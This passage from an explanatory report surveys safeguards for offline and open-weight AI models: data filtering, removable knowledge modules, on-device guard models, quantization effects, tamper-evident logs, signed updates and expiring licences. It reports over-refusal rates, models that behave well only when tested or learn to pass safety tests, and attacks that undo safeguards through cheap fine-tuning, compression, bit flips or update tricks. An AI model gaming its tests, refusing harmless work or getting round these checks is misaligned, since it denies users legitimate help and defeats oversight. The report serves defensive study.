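Rathi and Radford also addressed the common worry that a filtered model can't refuse questions on a subject it doesn't recognise. After refusal training, the model trained on data with phrases removed declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered other questions normally. It seems to have learned to separate familiar material from unfamiliar. The model trained with whole documents removed refused harmless questions almost as often as medical ones. Developers can therefore combine filtering with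 refusal training, but how well this works depends on the filter's design.

Maiwald and colleagues found a less durable result in protein models, which learn from the sequences of building blocks in proteins instead of from text. Biologists use these models for tasks such as predicting how a mutation will affect a virus. Developers typically publish the weights, and the usual safeguard is to filter viral data out of the training set. The team, which included researchers from AISI, trained models with up to 3 billion weights on data without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but had little effect on their predictions of other proteins, and the gap widened with model size. But fine-tuning on the removed proteins restored the lost ability, at a computing cost that rose from a negligible amount for the smallest models to at most about $80 for the largest.

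In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression to filtering. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting medical text. At about a billion weights, the model needed 2.09 million tokens of medical retraining to catch up with an unfiltered one, 20 times as many as the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone. In their smallest model, it needed three times as many. The method also hurt performance in biology somewhat more than filtering alone did.

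For a developer deciding whether to publish, the absolute cost of an attack matters more than the improvement over an older method, so multiples like this can give a false sense of security. At the price per token of the *Deep Ignorance* attack, 2.09 million tokens would cost about 34 cents. The two experiments aren't fully comparable, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a small model predicts medical text in general, while O'Brien's team asked specialist questions. The trend with size is encouraging, but the largest text models in these experiments have a few billion weights, and the strongest open models have hundreds of billions or more.

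### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering produces a single model that lacks the removed knowledge for every user, including vaccine researchers who need it. A developer that wants several versions has to train each from scratch. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRAM, a method that uses less compute and was developed at the company AE Studio with researchers from Anthropic.

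GRAM adds a small module to every layer of the network for each sensitive subject. In training, ordinary text updates the network's core as usual. Text about virology always updates the virology module but updates the core only some of the time, so most of the specialist knowledge collects in the module. The developer can delete the module before publishing the weights, or keep it in a hosted version for approved users. With four sensitive subjects, one training run gives 16 possible combinations of modules.

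The team trained models of 50 million to 5 billion weights with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language. At every size, deleting a module had about the same effect as filtering that subject out of the training data. The missing knowledge was also about as hard to restore in both cases. But the retraining used only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*. Roland and colleagues say that this represents a limited attacker, and they expect a more determined one to recover part of the knowledge.

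GRAM did better than filtering when the labels were incomplete, which they always are in practice. The researchers labelled only half the training data by subject. The filtered model did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model would after 85 per cent of its training, because the unlabelled virology papers stayed in the training data. With GRAM, the figure was 60 per cent. GRAM probably did better because a module that has specialised in virology also absorbs most of what the model learns from unlabelled virology papers. Some of the 60 per cent is harmless, since anyone who knows English can predict many of the words in a virology paper.

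This could ease a conflict seen in staged release, where safeguards against attackers also hindered defenders. A developer could publish a version without the cybersecurity module and host the complete one for vetted security teams. The developer would still need all four powers over the complete version, and a thief who stole those weights would get all of its capabilities. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. It has not applied GRAM to any of its Claude models and isn't sure that it ever will. Nobody has yet tested whether the separation survives post-training.

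*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a related method, REX, for pretrained models. It works with mixture-of-experts models, which are divided into many sub-networks, or "experts", and send each token to only a few of them. The developer adds new experts, moves the hazardous knowledge into them, and removes them before release. This avoids the expense of a new pretraining run. But as with unlearning, the original weights once held the knowledge, so a developer would want strong evidence that no usable trace remains.

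### Borrowed knowledge and general skills

Filtering dangerous information out of a model's training data doesn't stop the model from using that information when someone supplies it later. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and, for each one, gave the models a scientific abstract containing the answer. The filtered models did well on this open-book test. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the text.

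How much this matters depends on what the user can find. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can look up the dangerous text needs a model less. Casper and colleagues reply, in effect, that experts search better than novices, and a model with expert knowledge may likewise use a search engine better than one without it. They know of no direct test of this in large models. The problem is smaller on an air-gapped network, because the model can read only the documents on site. A filtered model could be a good choice there if the operator worries about a hostile employee and doesn't keep dangerous papers on the same server.

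Filtering also suits some subjects much better than others. The details of a rare virus appear in a small share of documents, and a model can do most of its work without them. Hacking draws on general programming, and defenders need much of the same knowledge to fix a software flaw that attackers need to exploit it. Casper and colleagues list hacking among the areas where nobody yet knows whether filtering can work. The results from GRAM's cybersecurity module don't resolve this, because the module learned from research papers and the team measured how well the model predicted such papers, not whether it could break into computer systems. Anthropic accepts that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

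This is a serious gap, since hacking has caused the most concern about open models in 2026. A developer could avoid training its model specifically to find vulnerabilities, but a model that is good at finding bugs in its user's code can probably find them in someone else's.

O'Brien, the lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, has since warned that companies may be treating filtering as more robust than it is. O'Brien thinks aggressive filtering may work for a time but will fail as models become more capable. One reason to expect this is that language models can already piece together facts that their training data only implies. A capable enough model might work out from ordinary textbooks what a filter had removed.

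### Why misalignment is harder to filter out

Safeguards in the weights would be especially useful against misalignment, because a misaligned model on a disconnected machine may have nobody watching it. But filtering removes particular facts, and a model needs no particular facts to conceal a mistake or ignore an instruction. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies, which a model can pick up from almost anything. They use this distinction to explain why, in earlier research, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour than models that had seen it. A model may even need some examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid.

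Developers can try to shape a model's tendencies by adding text to its pretraining data or removing text from it. The policymakers' explainer describes an experiment called Alignment Pretraining, in which researchers gave a model many artificial documents about AI systems that behave well. Its score for misaligned behaviour fell from 45 to 9 per cent, and part of the benefit remained after post-training. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining achieved most of the effect, so a developer might not have to retrain a model from scratch. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic suggest filtering out research on how AI systems could deceive people or sabotage their work, but they have not tested this.

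Adversarial users have less reason to remove these safeguards than to remove refusals. The bigger problem is telling whether the safeguards worked. A biology exam can show that a model lacks some knowledge, and if retraining doesn't quickly restore it, the developer has fairly good evidence for an inability argument. No comparable exam exists for honesty, because a model may behave well only during the test. If some misaligned behaviour remains, as it did in the experiment, someone still has to catch it after deployment.

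### Mistakes that go out with every copy

Filters also miss some of what they are meant to remove. In tests, the *Deep Ignorance* word search caught about 98 per cent of the relevant documents, so if a training collection contained 20,000 of them, about 400 would get through. The labelled examples were nearly all scientific papers, so the team generated versions of them as lectures, exams and articles to help the classifier recognise the same knowledge in other formats. A filter designed for English may miss a text in another language, and no filter covers a danger nobody had foreseen when training began.

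Casper and colleagues warn that a developer may discover such a fault only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. If the model is hosted, the developer can add a classifier to cover the gap the same day and retrain later. If the model runs on a disconnected site, the developer has to deliver a whole new set of weights, so it still needs the ability to change the deployed model, which the safeguard was supposed to make unnecessary. Once the weights are public, a corrected version helps little, because anyone who wants the dangerous knowledge will keep the old one. The last good time to find the fault is therefore after training but before publication, when a worst-case fine-tuning test can still change the decision to publish.

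Filtering out too much is easier to correct than filtering out too little. If a model lacks ordinary virology, a hospital can fine-tune its own copy on textbooks, but nobody can remove knowledge from everyone else's copies of a public model. The developer of a public model therefore has good reason to filter too broadly, as O'Brien and colleagues chose to do.

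## Checks and logs that run on the device

Filtering works poorly against hacking skills and misalignment, so a model that leaves its developer's servers may still need checks while people use it. Many of the checks used with a hosted model can run on the device instead. A second model can screen requests and answers, and simple rules can reject bad output. The system can also decline to answer when it has too little evidence, and keep a record of what it did. All of this takes memory, time and energy, which may be limited on the device.

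### Guard models and soft prompts

A guard model is a classifier that checks a request and the main model's answer together. If it classifies them as unsafe, the user gets a fixed refusal instead of the answer. The check delays even harmless answers, because it can't start until the main model has finished.

Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm compared a guard model of one billion weights with a substitute that needs fewer computing resources in *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026). They compressed four small models to four bits per weight, as a phone would need, and counted how many billions of calculations each token required.

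| Main model | Alone | With the guard | With a soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion weights | 2.15 | 4.60 (+114%) | 2.35 (+9%) |
| Qwen2, 1.5 billion | 2.84 | 5.28 (+86%) | 3.10 (+9%) |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 4.55 | 7.00 (+54%) | 5.00 (+10%) |
| Llama 3, 3 billion | 6.24 | 8.68 (+39%) | 6.80 (+9%) |

The paper reports that a guard doubles the computing requirements, but this is true only for the smallest model. The guard also needs 30 to 100 per cent more memory, while the soft prompt needs less than 1 per cent more.

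Shekar, Krishnan and Jain (2026), in *Nexus*, found that an 8-gigabyte phone in daily use has less than 2.5 gigabytes of memory for a model and its working data. At four bits per weight, a model with three billion weights takes about 1.5 gigabytes and the guard another 0.5, so the two would only just fit. Extra computing also heats the phone. In one comparison with identical settings, the phone generated 26 tokens a second at first and 15 later, when its battery had warmed to about 41 °C.

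A soft prompt is a set of learned vectors, here 100, that the system places in front of every request. It works like a standing instruction, but in numbers instead of words. To train it, Alfarra's team had the main model answer 10,000 prompts and the guard estimate how likely each answer was to be safe. They then adjusted the vectors until the model tended to repeat the answers the guard would pass and to refuse where the guard would block. The main model's weights stay the same, and the device no longer needs the guard.

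The training tries to reduce the distance between the guarded system and its substitute. If p(r) and q(r) are their probabilities of giving response r, the distance is

D = ½ × Σ |p(r) − q(r)|

For any score between −1 and 1, the two systems' averages can differ by at most 2D. If D were 0.05, for example, their shares of safe answers could differ by at most ten percentage points. This guarantee only limits how far the soft prompt's results can differ from the guard's, so the guard's mistakes carry over.

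A larger guard from the same family judged the results on HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests. It rated 71 per cent of the smallest model's responses safe without protection and 99 per cent with the guard. The soft prompt improved the safety of the two largest models by about 20 per cent. Against a well-known jailbreak, it raised the share of safe responses from 37 to 77 per cent. A judge from another company found a smaller gain for the smallest model, from 92 per cent safe without protection to 98 per cent with the soft prompt.

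The protection also makes models less useful. The largest model refused 27 per cent of 2,000 harmless prompts on its own, and 36 per cent with either the guard or the soft prompt. Its score on school mathematics fell by four points with the soft prompt. When the training used a different measure of distance, the model refused 85 per cent of the harmless prompts, so developers have to test for excessive refusals as well as harmful answers.

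### Rules before and after the model

*SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) combines several checks that need less computation around a model with four billion weights. The system first compares a request with a list of harmless patterns and admits it at once if it matches one. Otherwise, the system rejects the request if it matches a rule for known harmful requests or if a small classifier recognises a jailbreak. For an admitted request, the system decides how to respond, for example with extra care if the user may be at risk of self-harm, and searches for relevant documents. After the model answers, the system checks the answer for harmful content and for claims that the documents don't support. It also generates several more answers and compares them to check for instability.

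The unprotected model gave harmful answers to 15.75 per cent of the HarmBench requests, and the full system did so for 0.25 per cent. Removing the output checks made no difference, while removing the input checks raised the figure to 6.75 per cent. The input checks also saved time on these requests. The full system took 0.3 seconds on average, compared with 2.5 for the unprotected model, because most harmful requests never reached the model. Without the input checks, the system's average rose to 4 seconds. Harmless requests always have to go through the slower steps. Zhou and colleagues measured time but not memory or energy.

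The system did less well on harder material. It handled 83 per cent of 600 varied scenarios correctly, but only 70 per cent of those that tested for unsafe output, which often required judgement, as with a comparison between ethnic groups. In another test it stopped 88 per cent of harmful requests, against 69 per cent for the model alone, but it also stopped 10.5 per cent of harmless ones, against 1.5 per cent. The list of harmless patterns is also a weakness, because anyone who learns a pattern can use it to skip the other input checks.

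In one experiment, the input checks recorded their decisions as usual but could not block requests. The share of harmful requests the system stopped fell from 81.5 to 54 per cent. An operator who installs a monitor only to collect information therefore gives up much of its benefit.

### Declining to answer

An offline user often can't check whether an answer is correct, so a local assistant should recognise when it can't answer. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis tested this on their Raspberry Pi. They gave the assistant 950 encyclopaedia passages and asked 300 questions. A third had an answer in the passages, a third were on the same topics but had no answer there, and a third were about other topics. For each question, the model received the three most relevant passages and an instruction to answer only from them or say that it couldn't.

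They compared three layers of protection. First, the model could decline to answer by itself. Second, a simple rule called a validator replaced any reply that cited a passage but contained no answer with an explicit "I can't answer". Third, a score gate withheld the answer if even the best passage had too little in common with the question. "Risk" in the table is the share of answered questions that the system didn't answer correctly.

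| Model size | Typical time per question | Energy per question | Risk, model alone | Risk, with validator | Risk, with validator and gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 10 s | 77 J | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| 3 billion | 22 s | 174 J | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| 7 billion | 50 s | 399 J | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The fall in the failure rate from 0.81 to 0.46 looks better than it is, because the validator removed only empty replies. Of the smallest model's 140 replies, 27 were correct, 23 were wrong and 90 were empty. Without the validator, 113 of 140 counted as failures. With it, 23 of the remaining 50 did. Users still received the 23 wrong answers, but no longer received 90 empty replies that looked like answers. The validator is still worth having, since it takes almost no time or energy and removed no correct answers.

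The gate rejected 88 per cent of questions on topics the device had no information about, but only 28 per cent of unanswerable questions on familiar topics. It also removed between two and eight correct answers per hundred. The researchers tried a fourth layer, a small model that checked whether the passages supported the answer. It helped little, took more than two seconds per answer and used roughly 18 joules at the board's usual power. The researchers work for a company that sells software in this field, but they used public models and released their data.

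These measures protect people from mistakes but do little against misuse, because a convincing letter written for a fraudster can be free of mistakes.

### What compression does to refusals

To fit a model on a small device, engineers usually quantize it, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. In the simplest form, software divides each weight w by a scale S, rounds the result to a whole number and cuts off anything outside the permitted range:

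q = clip(round(w / S))

The device then uses S × q in place of the original weight. With four bits, q can take only 16 values. Suppose S is 0.1 and refusal training has moved a weight from 0.26 to 0.34. Both values round to 0.3, so the change disappears. A change from 0.34 to 0.36 grows to a change from 0.3 to 0.4. Rounding can therefore erase some effects of safety training and exaggerate others, while the model still writes fluently.

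Huang and colleagues describe how these rounding errors build up as each layer of the network passes its own to the next. An attacker's wording can add to their effect, so a prompt that the full model would resist may get through. Pruning, which deletes weights that seem unimportant, has a similar effect. Safety training is a small part of a model's training, so pruning software may delete the weights that carry it.

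Compressed models are also easier to damage physically. Attackers can sometimes flip a single bit in a memory chip by disturbing the cells next to it. This may barely change a 32-bit weight, but it can turn a 4-bit weight from 3 into −5. Huang and colleagues warn that one flipped bit in the wrong place could disable a safeguard.

Developers can reduce the damage from rounding by simulating it during training, so that the model learns weights that still work after rounding. Apple (2025) does this for its phone model, which has about three billion weights, each compressed to two bits (four possible values). The compressed file itself still has to be tested to check that the model's refusals remain intact. When a model's weights are open, people with no connection to its developer often compress it, as with the 37 compressed versions of GLM-5.3, and the developer's test results don't cover their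 files.

### A log that shows later edits

A local log lets someone reconstruct what a disconnected model did. Zhou and colleagues record the rule, evidence, outcome and time for every decision their checks make, including decisions to let a request through. An auditor can then see whether a harmful answer got past the input rules or the output filter. But anyone with access to an ordinary log file can edit it.

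A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable. It relies on a hash, a short code calculated from a piece of data. Changing even one character of the data changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same hash.

1. The device writes the first entry and stores its hash.
2. For each new entry, it combines the entry with the previous hash and calculates a new one: hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ), where eₙ is the entry and H the hash function.
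3. An auditor later repeats the calculation from the start and compares the results with the stored hashes.
4. If someone has altered entry 41, its hash no longer matches. If they also replaced that hash, entry 42 no longer matches, and so on to the end.

Someone who controls the device could still change entry 41 and recalculate every later hash. Another person has to hold a recent hash to detect changes to the entries before it. A common type of hash is 64 characters long when written out, so even an air-gapped site can send one to an auditor on paper each week. Someone could still change entries written after that hash, or delete them without breaking the chain. A security chip that signs each hash and counts the entries can reduce this risk.

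The chain also doesn't show whether an entry was true when the device wrote it, or whether the device recorded everything. Nobody will learn of a problem from the log until someone reads it, which could be months later. A site that needs a faster response has to connect the checks to an alarm that somebody on duty will notice.

Storage is rarely a problem for text logs. The agent in the earlier example took 20,000 actions a day. At two kilobytes per entry, six months of its log would take about 7.3 gigabytes, and the hashes would add just over 0.1 gigabytes. Video needs much more space. A robot with a camera that records five megabits a second fills 54 gigabytes a day. To save space, the robot can keep only the video from the minutes around an alarm. It can also delete its oldest log entries without breaking the chain, as long as it keeps the hash of the last deleted entry as the new starting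 point.

Privacy is harder to protect when the device keeps logs. The device can encrypt entries so that only the auditor can read them. It can also store the text separately and put only a hash of the text and a random number in the chain. The random number prevents anyone from identifying a short message by hashing likely ones. The operator can then delete the text after a month, and the auditor can still check that nobody has altered the rest of the log.

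### What Apple and Google put on their devices

Apple's built-in guardrails screen the inputs and outputs of its on-device model. *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models* (2025), an Apple talk for app developers, explains that the inputs include the app's instructions as well as the user's words. Apple leaves further safeguards to each app's developer, who might add a list of forbidden words, a classifier or an allergy warning on recipes. In its June 2026 account of its newest models, Apple says it uses separate guardrail models for different languages and doesn't train on users' interactions.

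Since Apple doesn't collect the conversations, it depends on people to report faults. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a discussion on Apple's developer forum, one participant complains that the guardrails on Apple's private cloud kept blocking harmless song analysis and treated identical requests inconsistently. The advice there is to send Apple the prompt in a bug report.

On Android phones, Gemini Nano runs in a system service called AICore. A diagram in Google's *Gemini Nano* documentation shows safety checks on both sides of the model. According to the Android Developers Blog (2024), AICore keeps no record of a request or its answer after processing them. It also has no direct internet access. This protects users well, but AICore itself leaves nothing for an investigator to read later. Google's *About Android AICore* says that a phone keeps the previous model for up to three days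 after an update and can switch back immediately if the new one fails. This helps if the new model crashes, but not if a fault in its behaviour takes a month to appear.

Robots need physical limits as well. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), the documentation for a model that runs on the robot, recommends combining a separate reasoning model that checks whether a task is safe, low-level controllers that prevent collisions and limit force, and safety mechanisms in the robot's hardware. Google currently gives the model only to selected testers and has evaluated it mainly on stationary two-armed robots.

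The first of these layers may not work offline. For the previous version, Google DeepMind (2025) handled the meaning and content of instructions through its Live API, an online service. Google DeepMind (2026) refers readers to Gemini 3.5 Flash for the newer reasoning model's limitations, so the two models are probably closely related, and the reasoning model may be too large to run on many robots. If a robot can't reach the model, the controllers would still stop the arm from hitting someone, but nothing would reject an instruction to put bleach in a drink. Google's robots are also designed to stop when a person comes close, though Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that this is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

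### Who can switch the checks off

An operator who keeps these checks on can also use them against a hostile user. Suppose an employee sends harmful requests to a hospital's local model, and each has a 12 per cent chance of getting through. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 92 per cent. If the system locks the account after three blocked requests until a supervisor steps in, the chance falls to 32 per cent. The hospital can do this without a connection, as long as the employee can't reset the counter or log in under another name.

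False alarms may tempt even a cooperative operator to remove a guard. If the guard refuses 10.5 per cent of harmless requests, as in the SAFESHIELD test, a clinic that makes 200 such requests a day will have about 21 refused. A vendor might keep more protection in place by offering a less sensitive setting than by making the clinic choose between the full guard and none.

Someone who has downloaded the weights can leave out all of these checks, or keep them to study them. Alfarra and colleagues expect that a strong attacker with access to the weights could find inputs that defeat their soft prompt.

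Phones are a mixed case because the user owns the device but the maker controls its system software. Most people can't easily remove the checks on the built-in model, but they can install an app that runs an open-weight model with no checks. The maker's safeguards therefore make only its own product safer.

### Models that keep learning

This section has so far assumed that the model's weights stay the same after installation. A device could instead adjust them during use, so that a coding assistant, for example, learns a team's habits from the suggestions its members accept. The model would then gradually diverge from the version that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how this could weaken the model's refusals without any attack. Most users who object to a refusal have a legitimate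 purpose, so a model that learns to satisfy them may learn to give in whenever someone objects. It may also pick up hacking knowledge from security engineers who use it for their work.

Storing notes or documents for the model to look up is safer than updating its weights, because the operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody has a reliable way to remove one harmful lesson from the weights. According to the essay, continual learning at large scale is still some way off for the most advanced models. Smaller local models may learn continually sooner, since Huang and colleagues already list gradual drift among the risks of adapting models on devices.

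One response is to limit how much the model may change from the tested version. The device could keep the original, test each new version on a fixed set of dangerous requests, and return to the original if the refusal rate falls by more than, say, five percentage points. It has to compare each version with the original, because a model whose refusal rate fell by half a point a week would pass every week-to-week comparison and still lose 26 points in a year. The test requests must also stay out of the learning data, or the model may learn to pass the test.

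Such a test is practical on a machine with mains power. At the Raspberry Pi's speed with the middle-sized model, 200 requests would take about 73 minutes and use about 10 watt-hours. A guard model or a person would then have to judge the answers, which takes additional work.

Learning also complicates repairs across a fleet. If 10,000 robots each learn from their own surroundings, the maker has 10,000 different models to support. A patch that works on the original model may fail on some of them, and replacing a robot's weights with a corrected version erases what it has learned. The essay suggests separating the parts of a model that carry its safety behaviour from the parts that learn, though developers don't yet have a mature way to do this. It also suggests logging what the model learns in each update, which would at least let an investigator work out when a robot's behaviour began to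 change.

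## Updates, expiry dates and hardware locks for models that are rarely online

Checks on a device can stop a harmful answer, but they can't repair the model or take it out of use. That requires outside intervention, though not necessarily over a network. A technician can carry a corrected model to an air-gapped site on a drive, as long as the device can verify that the update is genuine and current. A developer can also set the model to stop working unless someone renews its permission to run.

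### How a device checks an update

Suppose a manufacturer has repaired a diagnostic model that hospitals run on isolated servers. A secure update then works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer calculates a hash of every file and lists the hashes in a manifest, a short document that also gives the version number, an expiry date, the systems the update fits and the name of the signing key.
2. It signs the manifest with a private key that it keeps off the network. Each hospital's server already holds the matching public key, which can check signatures but not make them.
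3. A technician carries the files to the hospital.
4. The server checks the signature with the key named in the manifest, after making sure that this key isn't on its list of revoked keys, such as stolen ones.
5. The server recalculates the hashes to make sure that nobody has changed a file since the signing.
6. The server compares version numbers. The new one must be higher, or an attacker could reinstall an old version with a known fault.
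7. The server checks the expiry date and whether the update fits the system.
8. The server installs the new model beside the old one, tests it, switches over and stores the new version number.

The revocation list has to arrive the same way, so a site that has had no delivery since a key was stolen still accepts that key.

Engineers worked out most of these steps for ordinary software. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis point to two designs. The first, The Update Framework (TUF), divides signing among several roles and protects against rollback and "freeze" attacks. In a freeze attack, someone withholds new versions so that a device keeps running an old one. The second is a manifest design for connected devices from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. It requires a version number that only increases and allows an expiry date.

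The rising version number makes it harder to use rollback as a safety measure. OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o, but a server that refuses lower numbers would reject an older model. The manufacturer can get around this by signing the old weights again under a higher number, though this requires another delivery. It could also have the server keep the old model for a few days and switch back if the new one fails, as Android's AICore service does. However, an attacker inside the hospital might use those days to restore the faulty version.

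Large models are slow to deliver. An 18-gigabyte model takes 40 hours to download over a one-megabit-per-second satellite link. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies the model, might be 50 megabytes and arrive in seven minutes, and a new filter rule of a few kilobytes arrives almost at once. A developer can therefore send a rule today that blocks the worst answers, then send the repaired weights on a drive next month.

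### Nine attacks on an update

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured how much the later checks add on their Raspberry Pi. They updated a knowledge pack, the bundle of documents and search index the assistant answers from, and left the model's weights unchanged. Their basic verifier checked only that a trusted key had signed the pack and that the hashes matched. The layered verifier also checked the version number, expiry date, revocation list and compatibility. Both verifiers accepted a valid new pack. The table shows how each handled nine bad ones.

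| Pack | Signature and hashes only | Layered checks |
|---|---|---|
| Older version | Accepted | Refused |
| Current version issued again | Accepted | Refused |
| Expired | Accepted | Refused |
| Built for a different search model | Accepted | Refused |
| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Refused |
| Signed with a revoked key, but naming the current one | Accepted | Refused |
| Signed with an unknown key | Refused | Refused |
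| Altered passage | Refused | Refused |
| Index from a different build | Refused | Refused |

In the first four attacks, the pack had a valid signature from the publisher's current key but was old or unsuitable.

The extra checks take very little time. Verification took about 4.5 milliseconds with either verifier, while preparing the passages for search took 29 minutes on the device, so it makes sense to build packs elsewhere and only check them on site. The pack was small, but hashing an 18-gigabyte model at 500 megabytes a second would take 36 seconds, which is still short for a monthly job.

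The sixth attack got past the first version of the layered verifier. That version accepted a signature from any key it recognized, but checked the revocation list only for the key named in the manifest, so an attacker could sign with a revoked key and name the current one. The researchers found the mistake during review, corrected it and repeated all the tests. A manufacturer that shipped the same mistake to isolated sites would have to fix it through the faulty update channel.

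The tests also rely on three assumptions that the researchers did not check. An attacker must be unable to reset the stored version number, for example by copying an old disk image back onto the device. Changes to the list of trusted keys must themselves be authenticated, and a power cut halfway through activation must not leave the device in an inconsistent state.

### A valid signature on false information

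A signature shows who approved an update, but the approved content may still be wrong. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis chose 30 questions that their middle-sized model had answered correctly, wrote five false passages for each and signed the new pack with the publisher's own key. The layered verifier accepted the pack, as designed. The model then answered none of the 30 questions correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave a different wrong answer to one.

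Together, the checks on the assistant's answers stopped only one of the 14 planted answers. The false passages repeated the wording of the questions, so the search rated them as highly relevant, and a check on whether the documents supported the answer found that they did.

The attack was fairly crude. It added 150 similar passages to 950 genuine ones, and a careful editor might have noticed them before signing. Nobody can proofread weights this way, so a publisher has to rely on tests to detect a harmful change. The publisher can at least require two signatures, one from the team that built the update and one from the team that tested it. When the hospital tries an update on one machine first, it can also run its own test, using questions whose answers its doctors know.

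### Telling the time without a network

Expiry dates depend on the device's clock. If someone sets the clock to before an update's expiry date, the device will accept the expired update again. As Feretzakis and Papaspyridis note, version numbers still stop a device without a trusted source of time from installing an older version, but the device can't use them to detect that someone is withholding newer ones.

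Tampering and flat batteries are bigger problems for expiry dates than clock drift, because an ordinary quartz clock is wrong by only about ten minutes after a year. A device can store the latest time it has seen in any signed message and reject any earlier time, though an attacker can still hold the clock at that time. A separate security chip with its own battery is harder to reset. A satellite receiver can get the time without transmitting, but it needs a view of the sky, and a nearby transmitter can imitate the signal.

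At an air-gapped site, a technician can carry the time to the device. The device generates a random number, and the technician takes it to a time service, which signs the number together with the current date. The device accepts only a reply that contains its own number, so nobody can reuse an old reply. If the trip back takes two days, the device's clock will be two days slow, which hardly matters for an expiry date a month away.

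### Licences that lapse unless someone renews them

An expiry date on the permission to run can stop a model that is already in use, while an expiry date on an update only stops the device from installing it late. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a scheme for AI chips, called offline licensing, that puts such a limit on the permission to run. A cryptographic key works as a temporary password that unlocks a set amount of computation. Once the chip has used that amount, it shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until the operator gets a new licence.

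According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), firmware updates might make it possible to require renewable licences on chips already in use. A regulator could sign a licence for a single chip that expires after a set amount of computation or clock time. The operator of an air-gapped chip could receive the renewal on a physical drive.

A limit on computation needs only a counter that the operator can't reset. Suppose a clinic makes 200 requests a day and each uses 500 tokens. A monthly allowance of three million tokens would cover this. A thief who ran the stolen machine at 100 tokens a second would use up the allowance in just over eight hours. But if an epidemic tripled the clinic's requests, its allowance would run out after ten days. A time limit avoids this problem but needs a trusted clock.

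Licences can also give the developer back some ability to patch and monitor models, because it can renew a licence only if the site has installed the latest version and handed over its logs. In the earlier example of a device that connects every 30 days, a fault lasted 45 days on average, and longer if the operator ignored the patch. With a conditional licence, the model soon stops working if the operator ignores the patch.

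### How long a licence should last

A short licence limits how long a withdrawn model can keep running, but it also makes a working model more likely to stop during an emergency. Suppose a rescue service's devices normally connect every seven days and receive a new licence each time.

| Licence | Longest a withdrawn model can run on a device kept offline | Longest outage that every device survives |
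|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 10 days | 3 days |
| 30 days | 30 days | 23 days |
| 90 days | 90 days | 83 days |

The last column is seven days shorter than the licence because an outage may begin just before a device was due to connect. If a storm cut off 20 rescue teams for 14 days, teams with 10-day licences would have a working model for six and a half days on average and would lose a total of 150 days of use. With 30-day licences, they would lose no days of use.

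The longer licence has little downside in this case. Devices that keep connecting receive notice of a withdrawal within a week, however long their licences last. The extra 20 days matter only for devices that stay offline, and most of the rescue service's offline devices will be offline because of the storm. A short licence is much more valuable if thieves are likely to steal the devices and keep them offline on purpose.

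The same reasoning gives a rough rule. Extending a licence by one more day is worthwhile if

p × s > q × h

where p is the chance that an honest user is cut off and needs the model on that day, s is the harm if the model has stopped, q is the chance that a withdrawn model is still running on that day, and h is the harm it would do. If p is one in 1,000, s is 50 units, q is one in 10,000 and h is 100 units, the extra day prevents 0.05 units of expected harm and adds 0.01. Long outages are rarer than short ones, so p falls as the licence gets longer, and at some length the extension stops being worthwhile.

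A model's service can be reduced in stages. A rescue system could warn its operator two weeks before expiry, then drop routine functions and keep the urgent ones. Slowing the model down, as some chip proposals would, could be as dangerous as stopping it if a medical team needs an answer within seconds. The operator could also hold a sealed code that extends the licence once by 14 days and records the extension in the log. A thief who took both the code and the device could use the model for 14 more days, so the operator should store them separately.

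A licence usually expires because no renewal has arrived, but it may also expire because the developer has withdrawn the model for recommending dangerous doses. A disconnected team can't tell which has happened. Operators of medical systems therefore need a fallback even if they have an extension code, and developers should send urgent warnings by telephone or radio rather than wait for the licence to expire.

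### Proving what a machine runs

If ordinary software checks the licence, an operator with full access to the machine can delete the check. Hardware attestation can make this harder by giving the developer proof of what software the machine has loaded. When the machine starts, a protected part of the chip calculates a hash of each program, and it can do the same for the model's weights. The developer sends a random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes, using a private key that never leaves the chip. The developer then compares the hashes with those of the approved version. For an air-gapped machine, a technician can carry the number in and the signed reply out.

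The reply proves what the machine had loaded at that moment. It can't show whether the model's answers are good or who is asking the questions, and the operator may load something else the next day.

A chip can also use these hashes to enforce a rule without contacting anyone. The developer delivers the weights in encrypted form, and the chip decrypts them only if the hashes match the approved combination of model, filters and licence check. If the operator removes a filter, the hashes change and the weights stay unreadable. They also stay unreadable if someone copies the file to another machine, because that machine doesn't have the key. Some of the hardware for this exists. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that chips such as Nvidia's H100 have trusted execution environments, protected areas meant to keep code and data private even from other software.

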